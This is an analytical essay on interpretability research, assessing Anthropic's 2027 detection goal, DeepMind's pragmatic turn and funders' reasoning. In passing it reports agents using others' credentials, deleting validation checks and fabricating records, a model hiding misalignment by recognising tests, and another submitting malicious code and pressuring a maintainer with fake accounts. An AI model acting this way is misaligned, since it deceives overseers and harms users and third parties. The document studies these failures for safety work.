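Only the export controls could add years, and they would help interpretability only if the leading companies then slowed down. In a footnote, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down for safety, even within democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. Interpretability might therefore have to produce this evidence before it got more time to develop.

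Amodei's position had changed by late 2026. In *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*, Mathur (2026) describes a new essay in which Amodei calls for slowing development at this stage and giving governments the power to block a model's training or release. Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. This is some evidence that a company can slow down voluntarily, but six weeks is only about a tenth of a one-year lead.

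### What would count as success?

Amodei did not define the main terms of the 2027 goal. "Problems" could include anything from answering in the wrong language to secretly sabotaging research. "Most" could refer to kinds of problem or to individual cases. If it refers to cases, an inspection could find most problems and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Suppose some models have 90 minor faults and 10 dangerous ones. An inspection that finds 85 of the minor faults and one of the dangerous ones has found 86% of the problems but only 10% of the dangerous ones.

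"Reliably" doesn't specify how many false alarms are acceptable. An inspection that flagged every model would never miss a faulty one, but it would be useless. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is less than a month away as of early December 2026, or the end of it. Amodei also didn't say whether interpretability has to find a problem unaided. Auditors often notice strange behaviour first and then use the model's internals to explain it, which is valuable but arguably not detection.

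Anthropic could make the goal testable by giving auditors a fixed set of models without telling them which had problems. It would publish the recall and the false-alarm rate. A second team without access to the internals would provide a comparison. The set might look like this:

| Models | What they would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with natural problems that developers discovered after release | Recall on faults that nobody planted | Somebody has already found these faults, so the hardest ones are missing |
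| 20 with planted problems | Recall on faults whose cause researchers know | Planted faults may be easier to find |
| 20 with no known problem | False alarms | Some may have real faults, so reviewers would have to check each alarm |

With groups of this size, auditors would need to find at least 15 of the 20 problems to show that they could find most problems of that type. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 51% to 91%, while the interval for 14 starts at about 46%. Even if they raised no false alarms on the 20 models without known problems, they could only say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below about 14%. Anthropic should report results separately for natural and planted problems, and for dangerous and minor ones. The team with access to the internals would also have to do clearly better than the team without it, because otherwise the score would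 mostly reflect ordinary testing.

Developers already have naturally occurring problems to use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes agents that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

The test would gradually lose its value if Anthropic kept improving its tools on the same models, so an outside group should hold the audit models and regularly add new ones. Amodei, who described a similar danger, wanted developers to treat interpretability like a hidden test set, meaning examples they keep out of training so they can check the result fairly. He therefore advised against training production models on interpretability readings. He also advised against consulting the readings too often while adjusting a model, because each adjustment leaks a little information from the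 test into the training.

### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, writing in a personal capacity in May 2025, was more pessimistic. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. That view is appealing because a model skilled at deception can write whatever people want to read, but faking its own internal computation seems much harder. Nanda had come to think that people who made this argument excused flaws in interpretability that were as serious as those they criticised in behavioural tests.

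Nanda pointed out that interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and that researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check the results against. Models also seem to combine clean, understandable structure with many messy rules of thumb and half-learned habits. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part but could not be sure. Ruling it out might require understanding 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%, and nobody knows which. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools could not read it.

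Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he was discussing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. That standard is much higher than Anthropic's. A tool could miss a quarter of the problems in the models of 2027 and still meet Anthropic's goal. Amodei and Nanda could therefore both be right, but a company that met the 2027 goal would still need other defences.

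Nanda thought interpretability could be one of several imperfect safeguards. Probes that need little compute could screen everything a model does, and steering could stop the model from recognising that it is being tested. When a model did something strange, researchers could look at its internals for possible explanations, then test those in other ways. A safeguard that misses many problems still adds protection if it tends to catch the ones other safeguards miss.

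He discussed his change of mind with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025. His new view was that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, could be good enough alongside other techniques. Together, those figures leave up to a 19% chance of missing a particular concept at a particular moment. That might be acceptable if a dangerous plan involves many concepts over many steps, but much less acceptable if missing a single concept is enough to hide the plan.

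For the first very powerful systems, Nanda would have started by monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he considered easier to get working than interpretability. This advice, like Segerie's similar argument, looks weaker in late 2026. Nanda was also unsure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems began doing interpretability research, since they might achieve breakthroughs that he could not predict from the progress of human researchers.

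### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had meanwhile stopped aiming to reverse engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. They had hoped these tools could translate any activation into understandable features, which would have made many other interpretability problems far easier.

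Researchers judged an autoencoder mainly by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of features. Their designs improved by this measure, and the method still worked on very large models. But they did not know how much the improvement mattered. If the error falls from 30% to 20%, the remaining 20% could be unimportant noise, or it could include the feature an auditor needs.

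The team learned much more by trying to use the autoencoders for practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues report that probes built from a few understandable features mostly did not cope better with data unlike their training examples. The team had predicted that they would, because such probes should have less opportunity to rely on coincidences in the training data. Researchers got similarly poor results when they used the features to make models unlearn knowledge. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, but the team concluded that it would have progressed much faster if it had used practical tests from the start.

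Nanda and colleagues now begin with a real safety goal and choose a "proxy task", something researchers can measure today that should show progress towards that goal. They first try the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's reasoning, and recommend inventing a new technique only after these have failed.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They could discover that the original result was misleading without understanding most of the model. As in the blackmail experiment, the edit may have affected more than its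 intended target.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being evaluated, and found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluation awareness therefore makes test scores harder to interpret, but the tests still helped OpenAI compare models, because those that scored better also tended to behave better in real use.

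The DeepMind team also narrowed the question it wants interpretability to answer. If a model adds a security flaw to important code, its developer needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused. The team regards investigating one such act as much more achievable than proving that the model has no bad goals anywhere.

A weakness of this approach is that a proxy task can stop measuring what researchers care about. For example, a team that judges its steering by how much hidden misbehaviour it reveals might come to prefer edits that disrupt the model over edits that only stop it from recognising the test. The team's score would rise while its estimate of the model's real behaviour got worse. The DeepMind researchers advise others to look for flaws in their own proxy tasks, but it is hard to know when a task has stopped being useful if nobody can measure the real goal.

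### Is full understanding still worth seeking?

Another objection is that this approach will filter out the research most likely to produce a deep understanding of models. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and the result has to compete with simple behavioural methods on a practical task. A project that taught researchers something important but lost the comparison might be dropped. A commenter on the DeepMind post made the same point as Ngo, that nobody can predict the uses of basic science, and objected to favouring work that pays off within ten years. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, which could also substantially reduce the risk from AI.

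The most detailed case for continuing is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team. The author compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the overall picture can be wrong. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing at each step and can reveal several false assumptions at once. Full understanding should be most useful when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, for example when it might be scheming.

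The essay also argues that understanding is more likely to remain useful as AI changes. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. This is a good argument against relying only on tricks that happen to work on current models, though researchers could spend years understanding a design that companies then stop using.

Researchers can measure progress towards full understanding too. In one kind of test, they write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the model works as well as before, the explanation has captured what mattered. Goodfire's simulation of neurons from written descriptions was a test of this kind. In another kind, researchers replace everything outside a circuit and check whether the behaviour persists.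 On the strictest tests the essay's author can think of, every existing method scores zero.

The clearest progress has been in finding simpler circuits. In 2022 researchers described how a small model works out which person a sentence refers to, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left the MLP layers unexplained. For behaviour of roughly similar complexity, OpenAI's newer method finds circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a person can often understand fully in a day.

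But OpenAI achieved this by training new models that were easier to interpret, and the author accepts that the method cannot scale to the most advanced systems. The essay's next milestone is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. The author hopes lessons from each small model will help researchers understand a larger one.

A critic who commented on the essay doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, because a large model has absorbed far more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time does not help much, because to be certain of any answer, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it. Researchers who settle for answers that are probably right are close to doing what the DeepMind team recommends.

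The critic also mentioned two practical obstacles. When researchers disable part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, so the disabled part looks less important than it was. Some attention heads make the model's eventual answer less likely. Even so, the critic wanted the work to continue because it could lead to new tools that still work on very different models.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more optimistic. It compares AI researchers, who study closed systems that people built, with biologists, who are not discouraged by studying systems that nobody designed. AI researchers do have a big advantage over biologists, because they can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment exactly. But people designed only the architecture and the training process, and what the network learned may be as complicated as anything in biology.

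The 2026 findings about readable neurons strengthen the case for trying, because researchers may have better basic units to work with than they thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders do not know whether its methods apply to leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

None of this offers much hope of fully understanding AI models by 2027. One supporter commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought that existing research directions could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If Anthropic reaches its goal on time, it will almost certainly use methods that give only a partial understanding of models.

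### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's. Lindsey, who leads a "model psych" group within the team, told the Niskanen Center that the group investigates the minds of the company's models. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey said that for most of its history the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. Over the previous year, Lindsey said, it had moved substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

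Six to 18 months from December 2026 is June 2027 to June 2028, so some of the team's work may pay off before the end of 2027, but much of it could pay off later.

One of Anthropic's priorities is to monitor models, during training and in use, for misalignment that they do not put into words. Such a monitor could count towards the 2027 goal, particularly if it found problems that the best text monitors missed. The team also continues to study how models think and how training on one set of examples changes their behaviour elsewhere. If researchers understood that well enough, they could anticipate some problems before training a model.

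Another priority is to find the causes of past misbehaviour. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision. Anthropic also wants to explain the causes clearly to the public.

In one of the incidents, during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

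These results are evidence against the innocent explanation that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real. But the model may not have believed what it was told, since testers often invent people and organisations. Replaying the scenario, a black-box method, cannot easily show whether the model believed it. Reading the model's activations might, if this could distinguish statements the model accepted as true from those it had merely read.

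Investigating incidents could improve later inspections by giving auditors real examples of what misaligned reasoning looks like inside a model. An incident can also help auditors judge the earlier inspection. If they examined the model before release and found no sign of the tendency behind the incident, it should count as a miss. Anthropic could publish how often that happened, which would give a useful first estimate of the share of naturally occurring problems that inspections catch.

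### How far Anthropic has got

The 2027 goal does not appear in Anthropic's current *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals as of October 19, 2026. The goals with deadlines concern security, misuse, monitoring of its own AI development, and policy. On the same day, Anthropic retired its one alignment goal, which concerned keeping its models in line with the document that describes how Claude should behave, saying it wanted to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. Anthropic did not say whether it still holds the interpretability goal.

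The same roadmap includes a goal that outsiders can assess more easily. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the people it paid to look for them. It tested both on the same eight questions about biological weapons, against three generations of safeguards, for 24 comparisons. The system matched the best human attempt once and beat it 23 times. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete before its deadline of January 1, 2027. The company still had to judge whether the system's findings were more substantial overall, but readers can see much of the evidence behind that judgement.

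Anthropic has published nothing comparable for interpretability. It has made real progress since April 2025 by regularly using interpretability in model assessments, with tools such as the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built. But nobody has published the share of natural problems that such tools find, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident in Anthropic's methods as a whole.

Other developers do not rely on internal inspection either. OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. None of these methods requires reading a model's activations, though Goodfire will study internals in a separate assessment.

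On the published evidence, Anthropic has not met the goal and is very unlikely to by the start of 2027. A narrow version looks achievable by the end of that year, if "most problems" means most of the misbehaviour that developers see regularly. Probes can already detect some common problems, such as reward hacking, when researchers have good examples to train them on, and better monitors might be enough to meet this narrow version. Reliably detecting rare or deliberately hidden goals looks much further away, because researchers have few real examples to learn from and no good way to measure what they miss.

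AI could change this forecast by doing more of the research. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams in fields that include AI. Such systems could run far more interpretability experiments than people can. But they would also speed up the development of new models, so auditors could have better tools and still fall further behind. Auditors would also have to check research done by AI systems that might themselves be misaligned.

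## Which arguments did philanthropic and public funders rely on?

Anthropic itself pays for the research behind its 2027 goal. Researchers at universities and nonprofits depend more on foundations and governments, some of which have published their reasons for funding interpretability. In 2021 the main published argument was that people could find unexpected dangers by reading a network as engineers read code. By 2026 one foundation had a much narrower goal. It wanted tools that detect and reduce deception better than methods that ignore a model's internals.

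### What counts as relying on an argument

A funder relies on an argument if it would have spent its money differently without that argument. Outsiders can rarely check this, but an exclusion is good evidence, because the funder turns away work it could have paid for. A requirement that every applicant has to meet is also good evidence. A general statement that interpretability could make AI safer is weaker evidence, because the funder can publish it without giving anything up and it may serve mainly to attract applicants.

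Funders often explain individual grants in a single sentence. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, recommended $70,000 for Neel Nanda's independent research, explaining only that his work aimed to improve human understanding of neural networks. Nanda collected 19 arguments for why such understanding might make AI safer, but the grant's explanation doesn't show which of them, if any, persuaded the funder.

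Funders' private reasons may have had little to do with any theory of change. Coefficient Giving's early AI safety money went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), and grantees were largely free to explore different approaches. A grant to an interpretability researcher could therefore have been a bet on a promising person in a very small field.

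Advice to funders isn't evidence of which arguments they relied on either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a case to the US government based on military, intelligence and economic uses of AI. It shows what advocates thought might persuade officials, which may differ from what actually persuaded them.

### 2021: reading a network as engineers read code

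In 2021 Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited proposals in four areas, including interpretability. Applicants could normally ask for up to $1 million over up to two years. They had to explain how a successful project would help avoid particular failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI would leave people with little or no influence over the future. Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically, so at least on paper, funding depended on a plausible theory of change.

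Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the programme, connected interpretability mainly with one kind of failure, in which an AI system behaves well in training but competently pursues a goal nobody intended when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Human feedback can't correct this behaviour during training because it hasn't appeared yet. Beckstead and Bergal hoped that researchers who understood the network could discover such failures in advance.

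Olah, the field's best-known advocate, wrote the detailed argument for funding it. He divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can catch known problems by testing and, he hoped, fix them with human feedback. He was much less sure how they would deal with problems that nobody thought to test for. The extreme case was a "treacherous turn", in which a model deliberately behaves well only until training ends.

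Software engineers also face problems they did not anticipate. Besides testing, they review each other's code and sometimes verify its properties systematically. This is possible because they can read the code. Olah compared a network's parameters to the low-level assembly instructions of a complex program. If researchers could turn the parameters back into algorithms that people understand, auditors might catch unexpected problems in the same way.

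His example of an unexpected problem came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers had found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other personal characteristics, and saw some of them influence the model in worrying ways. A neuron for Asian culture, for instance, made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Work on bias at the time mostly covered a few categories such as race and gender, so interpretability had revealed problems that the usual tests didn't cover. But anyone who had thought of those other categories could have tested for them without examining the model's internals.

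Olah acknowledged that the field had far to go. The largest circuit reverse engineered so far had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, had 175 billion, 3.5 million times as many. He hoped that researchers would find repeated structure that made the task smaller. In the early layers of image models, many neurons are rotated or rescaled copies of one another, and recognising this can simplify a circuit by a factor of up to 50. A similar reduction for GPT-3 would still have left it 70,000 times as large as the largest reverse-engineered circuit.

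He also imagined researchers discovering that 0.1% of a model handled all its social reasoning, which would let auditors looking for deception concentrate on that part. In GPT-3, that part would have had 175 million parameters, still 3,500 times as many as the largest circuit anyone had understood.

Neurons with several meanings were another obstacle. An auditor can recognise bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but it is much less clear what to conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. The 2026 findings that most neurons have one main function make this obstacle look smaller than it did when Open Philanthropy was choosing its grantees.

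Olah made a much stronger case that testing is insufficient than that reading a network's parameters would work. Programmers write most code so that other people can read it, but nobody does this for a network's parameters. Five years later, no published audit clearly shows people finding an unsuspected goal by reading a model that otherwise seemed normal. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding work that might not succeed, and it more or less acknowledged this when it called fully understanding even one modern network an aspirational goal.

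### Christiano's case for a warning

Paul Christiano supported the programme for a somewhat different reason. His simplest argument, in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (request for proposals), was that interpretability would give people a much clearer warning. With a reasonably complete account of how a network was thinking, they could see if it behaved well only because someone was watching. He thought a warning would be a start, but did not assume that people would then fix the problem.

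This argument can hold even if researchers understand models less well than Olah's audits require. Christiano thought even partial understanding could help settle disputes about how models would behave in new situations and when they might become dangerous. But the argument also depends on someone responding to the warning, and researchers cannot provide that response.

Christiano placed the use of interpretability in training second. Researchers might use it to find situations in which a model would behave badly, to stop the model from developing deceptive intentions, or to learn what it knows and so judge its answers better. Some of these uses would mean training against the tools, and he didn't know whether any tool could withstand that. He valued the warning so highly because researchers could get it without training against the tool.

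Christiano was less worried than Olah about scale. He thought the field's main problem was that researchers almost never understood anything properly, even in small models. In one experiment, researchers had disabled a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image model, which reduced its accuracy by 3.3%, and then replaced them with a hand-written curve detector that recovered about half the loss. Christiano wanted them to improve the replacement until it worked at least as well as the original. He expected that if people could do this reliably for small pieces, they could eventually automate the same steps for large models.

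Christiano described these as off-the-cuff thoughts and said he wasn't an expert in interpretability. They show what an influential safety researcher found persuasive in 2021, but there is no public evidence that they affected which projects got money.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy chose its grantees in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a total of $16,604,737 for all the research directions. Open Philanthropy's earlier version of the record listed $14,459,002. Six of the 24 recipients in the later version, or a quarter, worked on interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse and Yonatan Belinkov. The amounts for each direction are not public, so interpretability's share of the money is unclear.

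Some later grants were clearly for interpretability, though their published explanations offer even less argument. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Bau's group at Northeastern University $562,128 to study large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024), which covers a further $1,095,017, again states the research subject and the funder's focus on risks from advanced AI but does not explain how the research would reduce those risks. Open Philanthropy also recommended $116,072 for Sam Marks to work in Bau's laboratory.

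A $1 million grant to Harvard University was for more specific work by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who would investigate how far language models had developed internal models of the user and of themselves as distinct agents, according to Open Philanthropy. This might matter for deception, since a model that represents what a user believes is better placed to mislead that user. But that is a guess about the funder's reasoning, because the published description also mentions controllability and safety in general.

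Some of the money went towards training people. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes $737,000 for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do research, create free course materials and run a mentorship programme. With Nanda's grant, these six came to about $3.6 million as announced. Repeated support for Bau suggests that Open Philanthropy was pleased with the earlier work, but it doesn't show which safety argument Open Philanthropy thought the work had strengthened.

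### 2025: does it beat the simpler method?

Open Philanthropy's second large call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), can be compared directly with its first. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and more if it received enough good applications. It said it was especially eager to fund eight of these areas and would set a high bar for three.

Seven of the 21 areas came under "model transparency", but only one of them, practical applications of white-box methods, had a star. Open Philanthropy wrote that such applications had so far been limited, and that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability beat black-box methods. It wanted projects that used a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as steering the model, finding inputs that make it misbehave or bringing out its full ability during a test.

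In its detailed criteria, Open Philanthropy (2025) required applicants in this area to compare their methods with the strongest black-box alternatives. It gave examples where interpretability methods had not outperformed those alternatives. In one, Durmus and colleagues found that steering a model with sparse autoencoder features reduced bias no better than a well-written prompt. Open Philanthropy expected current techniques to fail at many of the safety tasks it listed, and invited researchers to find out why. It added that a white-box method could perform worse than the alternatives on its own and still improve a combination of methods, which is the kind of contribution Nanda later hoped for.

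The 2021 programme had not required such a comparison. Olah's text had focused on problems nobody had anticipated, and comparing methods on known tasks is a poor way to measure progress on those. By 2025 the funder wanted evidence from tasks that researchers could score. Applications closed in April, the month Amodei published his essay. One of the field's main supporters was asking whether interpretability could beat prompting while Anthropic was aiming to detect most model problems by 2027.

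Work closer to the old programme was still eligible but had no star. It included finding features and studying toy models, which are small networks built to isolate one puzzle about larger ones. For work on features, Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders and preferred substantially different ideas to small improvements. It put a dagger next to the design of more transparent models, a subject with "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

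Open Philanthropy didn't star probes either. It thought they might help when the monitoring model was weaker than the model it monitored, or was secretly cooperating with it. But as far as it knew, nobody had shown that probes were useful for realistic oversight. It was especially interested in a probe that tracked truth and falsehood, because an accurate lie detector would help catch many other kinds of misconduct.

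The other starred area that uses a model's internals is estimating the probability of rare behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to understand those internals. Suppose a model does something terrible on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Researchers hope to estimate such small probabilities from the statistics of the model's activations, without ever seeing the behaviour. Open Philanthropy grouped this with theoretical work meant to provide the trust that people hope to get from interpretability, but "without humans having to understand any specific AI model in all its details".

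The 2021 worry about unfamiliar situations therefore remained, as did some hope for deeper understanding. In its long-term case, which concerned AI far beyond human ability, Open Philanthropy wanted ways to predict how models would act in new settings. One possible way was to make the models' internal structure transparent to people, and another was to develop theory that doesn't require such understanding.

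A missing star is weaker evidence than an exclusion, since Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund the area. It also warned that its choices leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, and did not claim to have ranked research by importance. A breakdown of the grants by area would be more informative, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published one. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with the team, mentions more than $150 million in technical safety grants in 2025, a total that covers far more than this call.

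### 2026: one named problem

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, limited its 2026 pilot programme to interpretability methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer them away from it. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project. Proposals were due on May 26, with decisions expected that summer.

The foundation described interpretability as "uniquely promising" for reducing the risk of deception, because models already mislead users on simple tasks and people often can't check an answer themselves. It considered trained probes the best existing way to detect such behaviour, but conceded that no detector yet worked for all kinds of deception and that nobody could reliably steer a model to be completely truthful.

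Experiments in 2026 support only part of this. Probes caught more sabotage than most monitors that could not read the agent's reasoning, but simpler methods matched or beat probes in other tests. "Uniquely promising" therefore overstates the evidence, although it may turn out to be right for models whose written reasoning people can't trust.

Schmidt Sciences seemed to treat the argument for interpretability more as something to test than as settled. It wanted tools that outperformed methods without access to a model's weights, and was also interested in negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beat steering based on interpretability. If the pilot made meaningful progress, the foundation might invest significantly more.

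Its definition of deception was much broader than the strategic deception that safety researchers worry about most. It included misplaced confidence, flattery that overrides the truth, evasiveness and false claims about the model's own abilities, as well as tampering with evidence. Researchers can find many real examples of these behaviors, which makes projects practical. But a tool that catches flattery may fail on a model that is trying to hide a goal, so success in the pilot would not by itself support the more ambitious safety argument.

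The foundation would consider some topics only if the project also measured its effect on detecting or reducing deception. These were general-purpose auditing, forecasts of how models generalise, getting models to show their full ability, applications in science, and distilling knowledge from models (the core of microscope AI). It also would not fund projects that only developed better training objectives for sparse autoencoders. Under these rules, it would probably have rejected a proposal, in the spirit of Olah's 2021 text, to reverse engineer part of a network because something unexpected might be there.

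Schmidt Sciences also considered other arguments in a separate programme on trustworthy AI, which offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another. The funder asked, as open questions, when models have internal representations of goals, whether editing features or circuits works better than ordinary training, and what evidence would justify relying on a deception detector in a safety case. Applicants could answer many of these questions without interpretability.

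Requiring a comparison with black-box methods is sensible, but it favours problems that somebody has already named, because researchers can most easily show that one detector beats another when they have labelled examples. An auditing game can compare methods on a problem unknown to the auditors, but these games are expensive and rely on planted flaws. The funders' stricter standard of evidence may therefore be moving money away from research based on the argument that first attracted them, even though nobody has shown that argument to be wrong.

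### The UK's Alignment Project

The largest public programme with a published case for interpretability is probably the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Some of its money is private. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the original backers, and later partners included Microsoft and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. By then the programme had £27 million for all areas of alignment.

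The Alignment Project gave reasons for four kinds of interpretability research. The most familiar was lie detection. The project argued that many future risks would shrink if people could ensure that AI systems were honest. Its questions included whether some internal mechanism is involved in every lie, and whether researchers can separate a model's intention to deceive from its belief about what is true.

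It also wanted tools that would keep working on future models, which might use concepts alien to people or reason without words. It suggested testing existing tools on superhuman chess programs and biological models, where such concepts may already exist, to learn how the tools fail rather than to use the models' knowledge.

The other two kinds concern what researchers could do with access to a model's internals. They might edit what a model believes about its situation to provoke misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss, much as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude's suspicion that it was being tested. The Alignment Project acknowledged that nobody had yet made such editing a reliable, central technique. Researchers might also use a model's internals to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. Developers could then train the model on those situations, which would make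 it less likely to misbehave unexpectedly once people began using it. Of all the funders' arguments, this one is closest to Olah's concern with unknown problems, and it adds a way to correct those problems, which he left open.

Interpretability was only one part of UK AISI's broad research agenda. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. The institute's *Our priority research areas* adds that a more detailed description doesn't mean an area is more important, so long lists of interpretability questions are poor evidence of how much the institute planned to spend on them.

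The first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Reviewers considered relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their theories of change. UK AISI chose three of the funded projects to describe. LawZero is designing an AI whose parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect its reasoning. A group of economists is studying incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Ganguli had received an interpretability grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but none of these three projects tries to reverse engineer an existing model. Three examples are too few to characterize the other 57 projects, but they show that a funder worried about hidden goals has alternatives to interpretability.

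Ministers also had an economic reason. At the launch, the government argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also spoke of protecting the public from the most serious risks. The two aims are compatible, but wider adoption could increase some risks if people come to trust systems before the research justifies that trust.

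### The American case for predictability

The US government based its case for interpretability more on using AI than on the risk that AI systems have hidden goals. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for the country to innovate faster than its competitors and remove unnecessary regulation. The plan supports interpretability under its innovation pillar, in a passage that begins with how poorly people understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems (Insurance Journal, 2025).

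ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* argues that interpretability matters because unpredictable AI is unacceptable in defence and intelligence work. An officer who can't tell when a system will fail may be unable to use it, however capable it is. This argument applies even if the system has no goals of its own. For example, a model that misreads a satellite image because of a flaw in its training data is also dangerous, and interpretability could help explain the mistake.

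The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. But the plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense points out, and was not an executive order.

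In 2026 the same three bodies were collaborating on a programme called AI Forge. Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence* reports that the programme aims for AI that is reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators and secure against adversaries. It asked universities to say by June 22 what they could contribute. Such a request for information is an early step that does not commit the government to any grants, and "understandable to its operators" could equally mean a clear on-screen explanation or a reverse-engineered circuit.

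DARPA is also funding an approach that could make some interpretability work unnecessary. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can verify a system's conclusions by proof. Its designers build the explanation into the system, so they don't have to recover it afterwards. If this worked for general-purpose AI, it would make systems more predictable, as the government wants, without anyone having to interpret a trained network. Language models are a long way from such designs today.

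### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit formerly called Sequent. This was far more than any of the interpretability grants above. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full sum is almost ten times the total that Open Philanthropy recommended across all areas after its 2021 call.

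Resolution's staff could make this look like money for interpretability. Resolution brings together people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research organisation that began with singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of which solutions a network settles on during training, and developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network as it learns.

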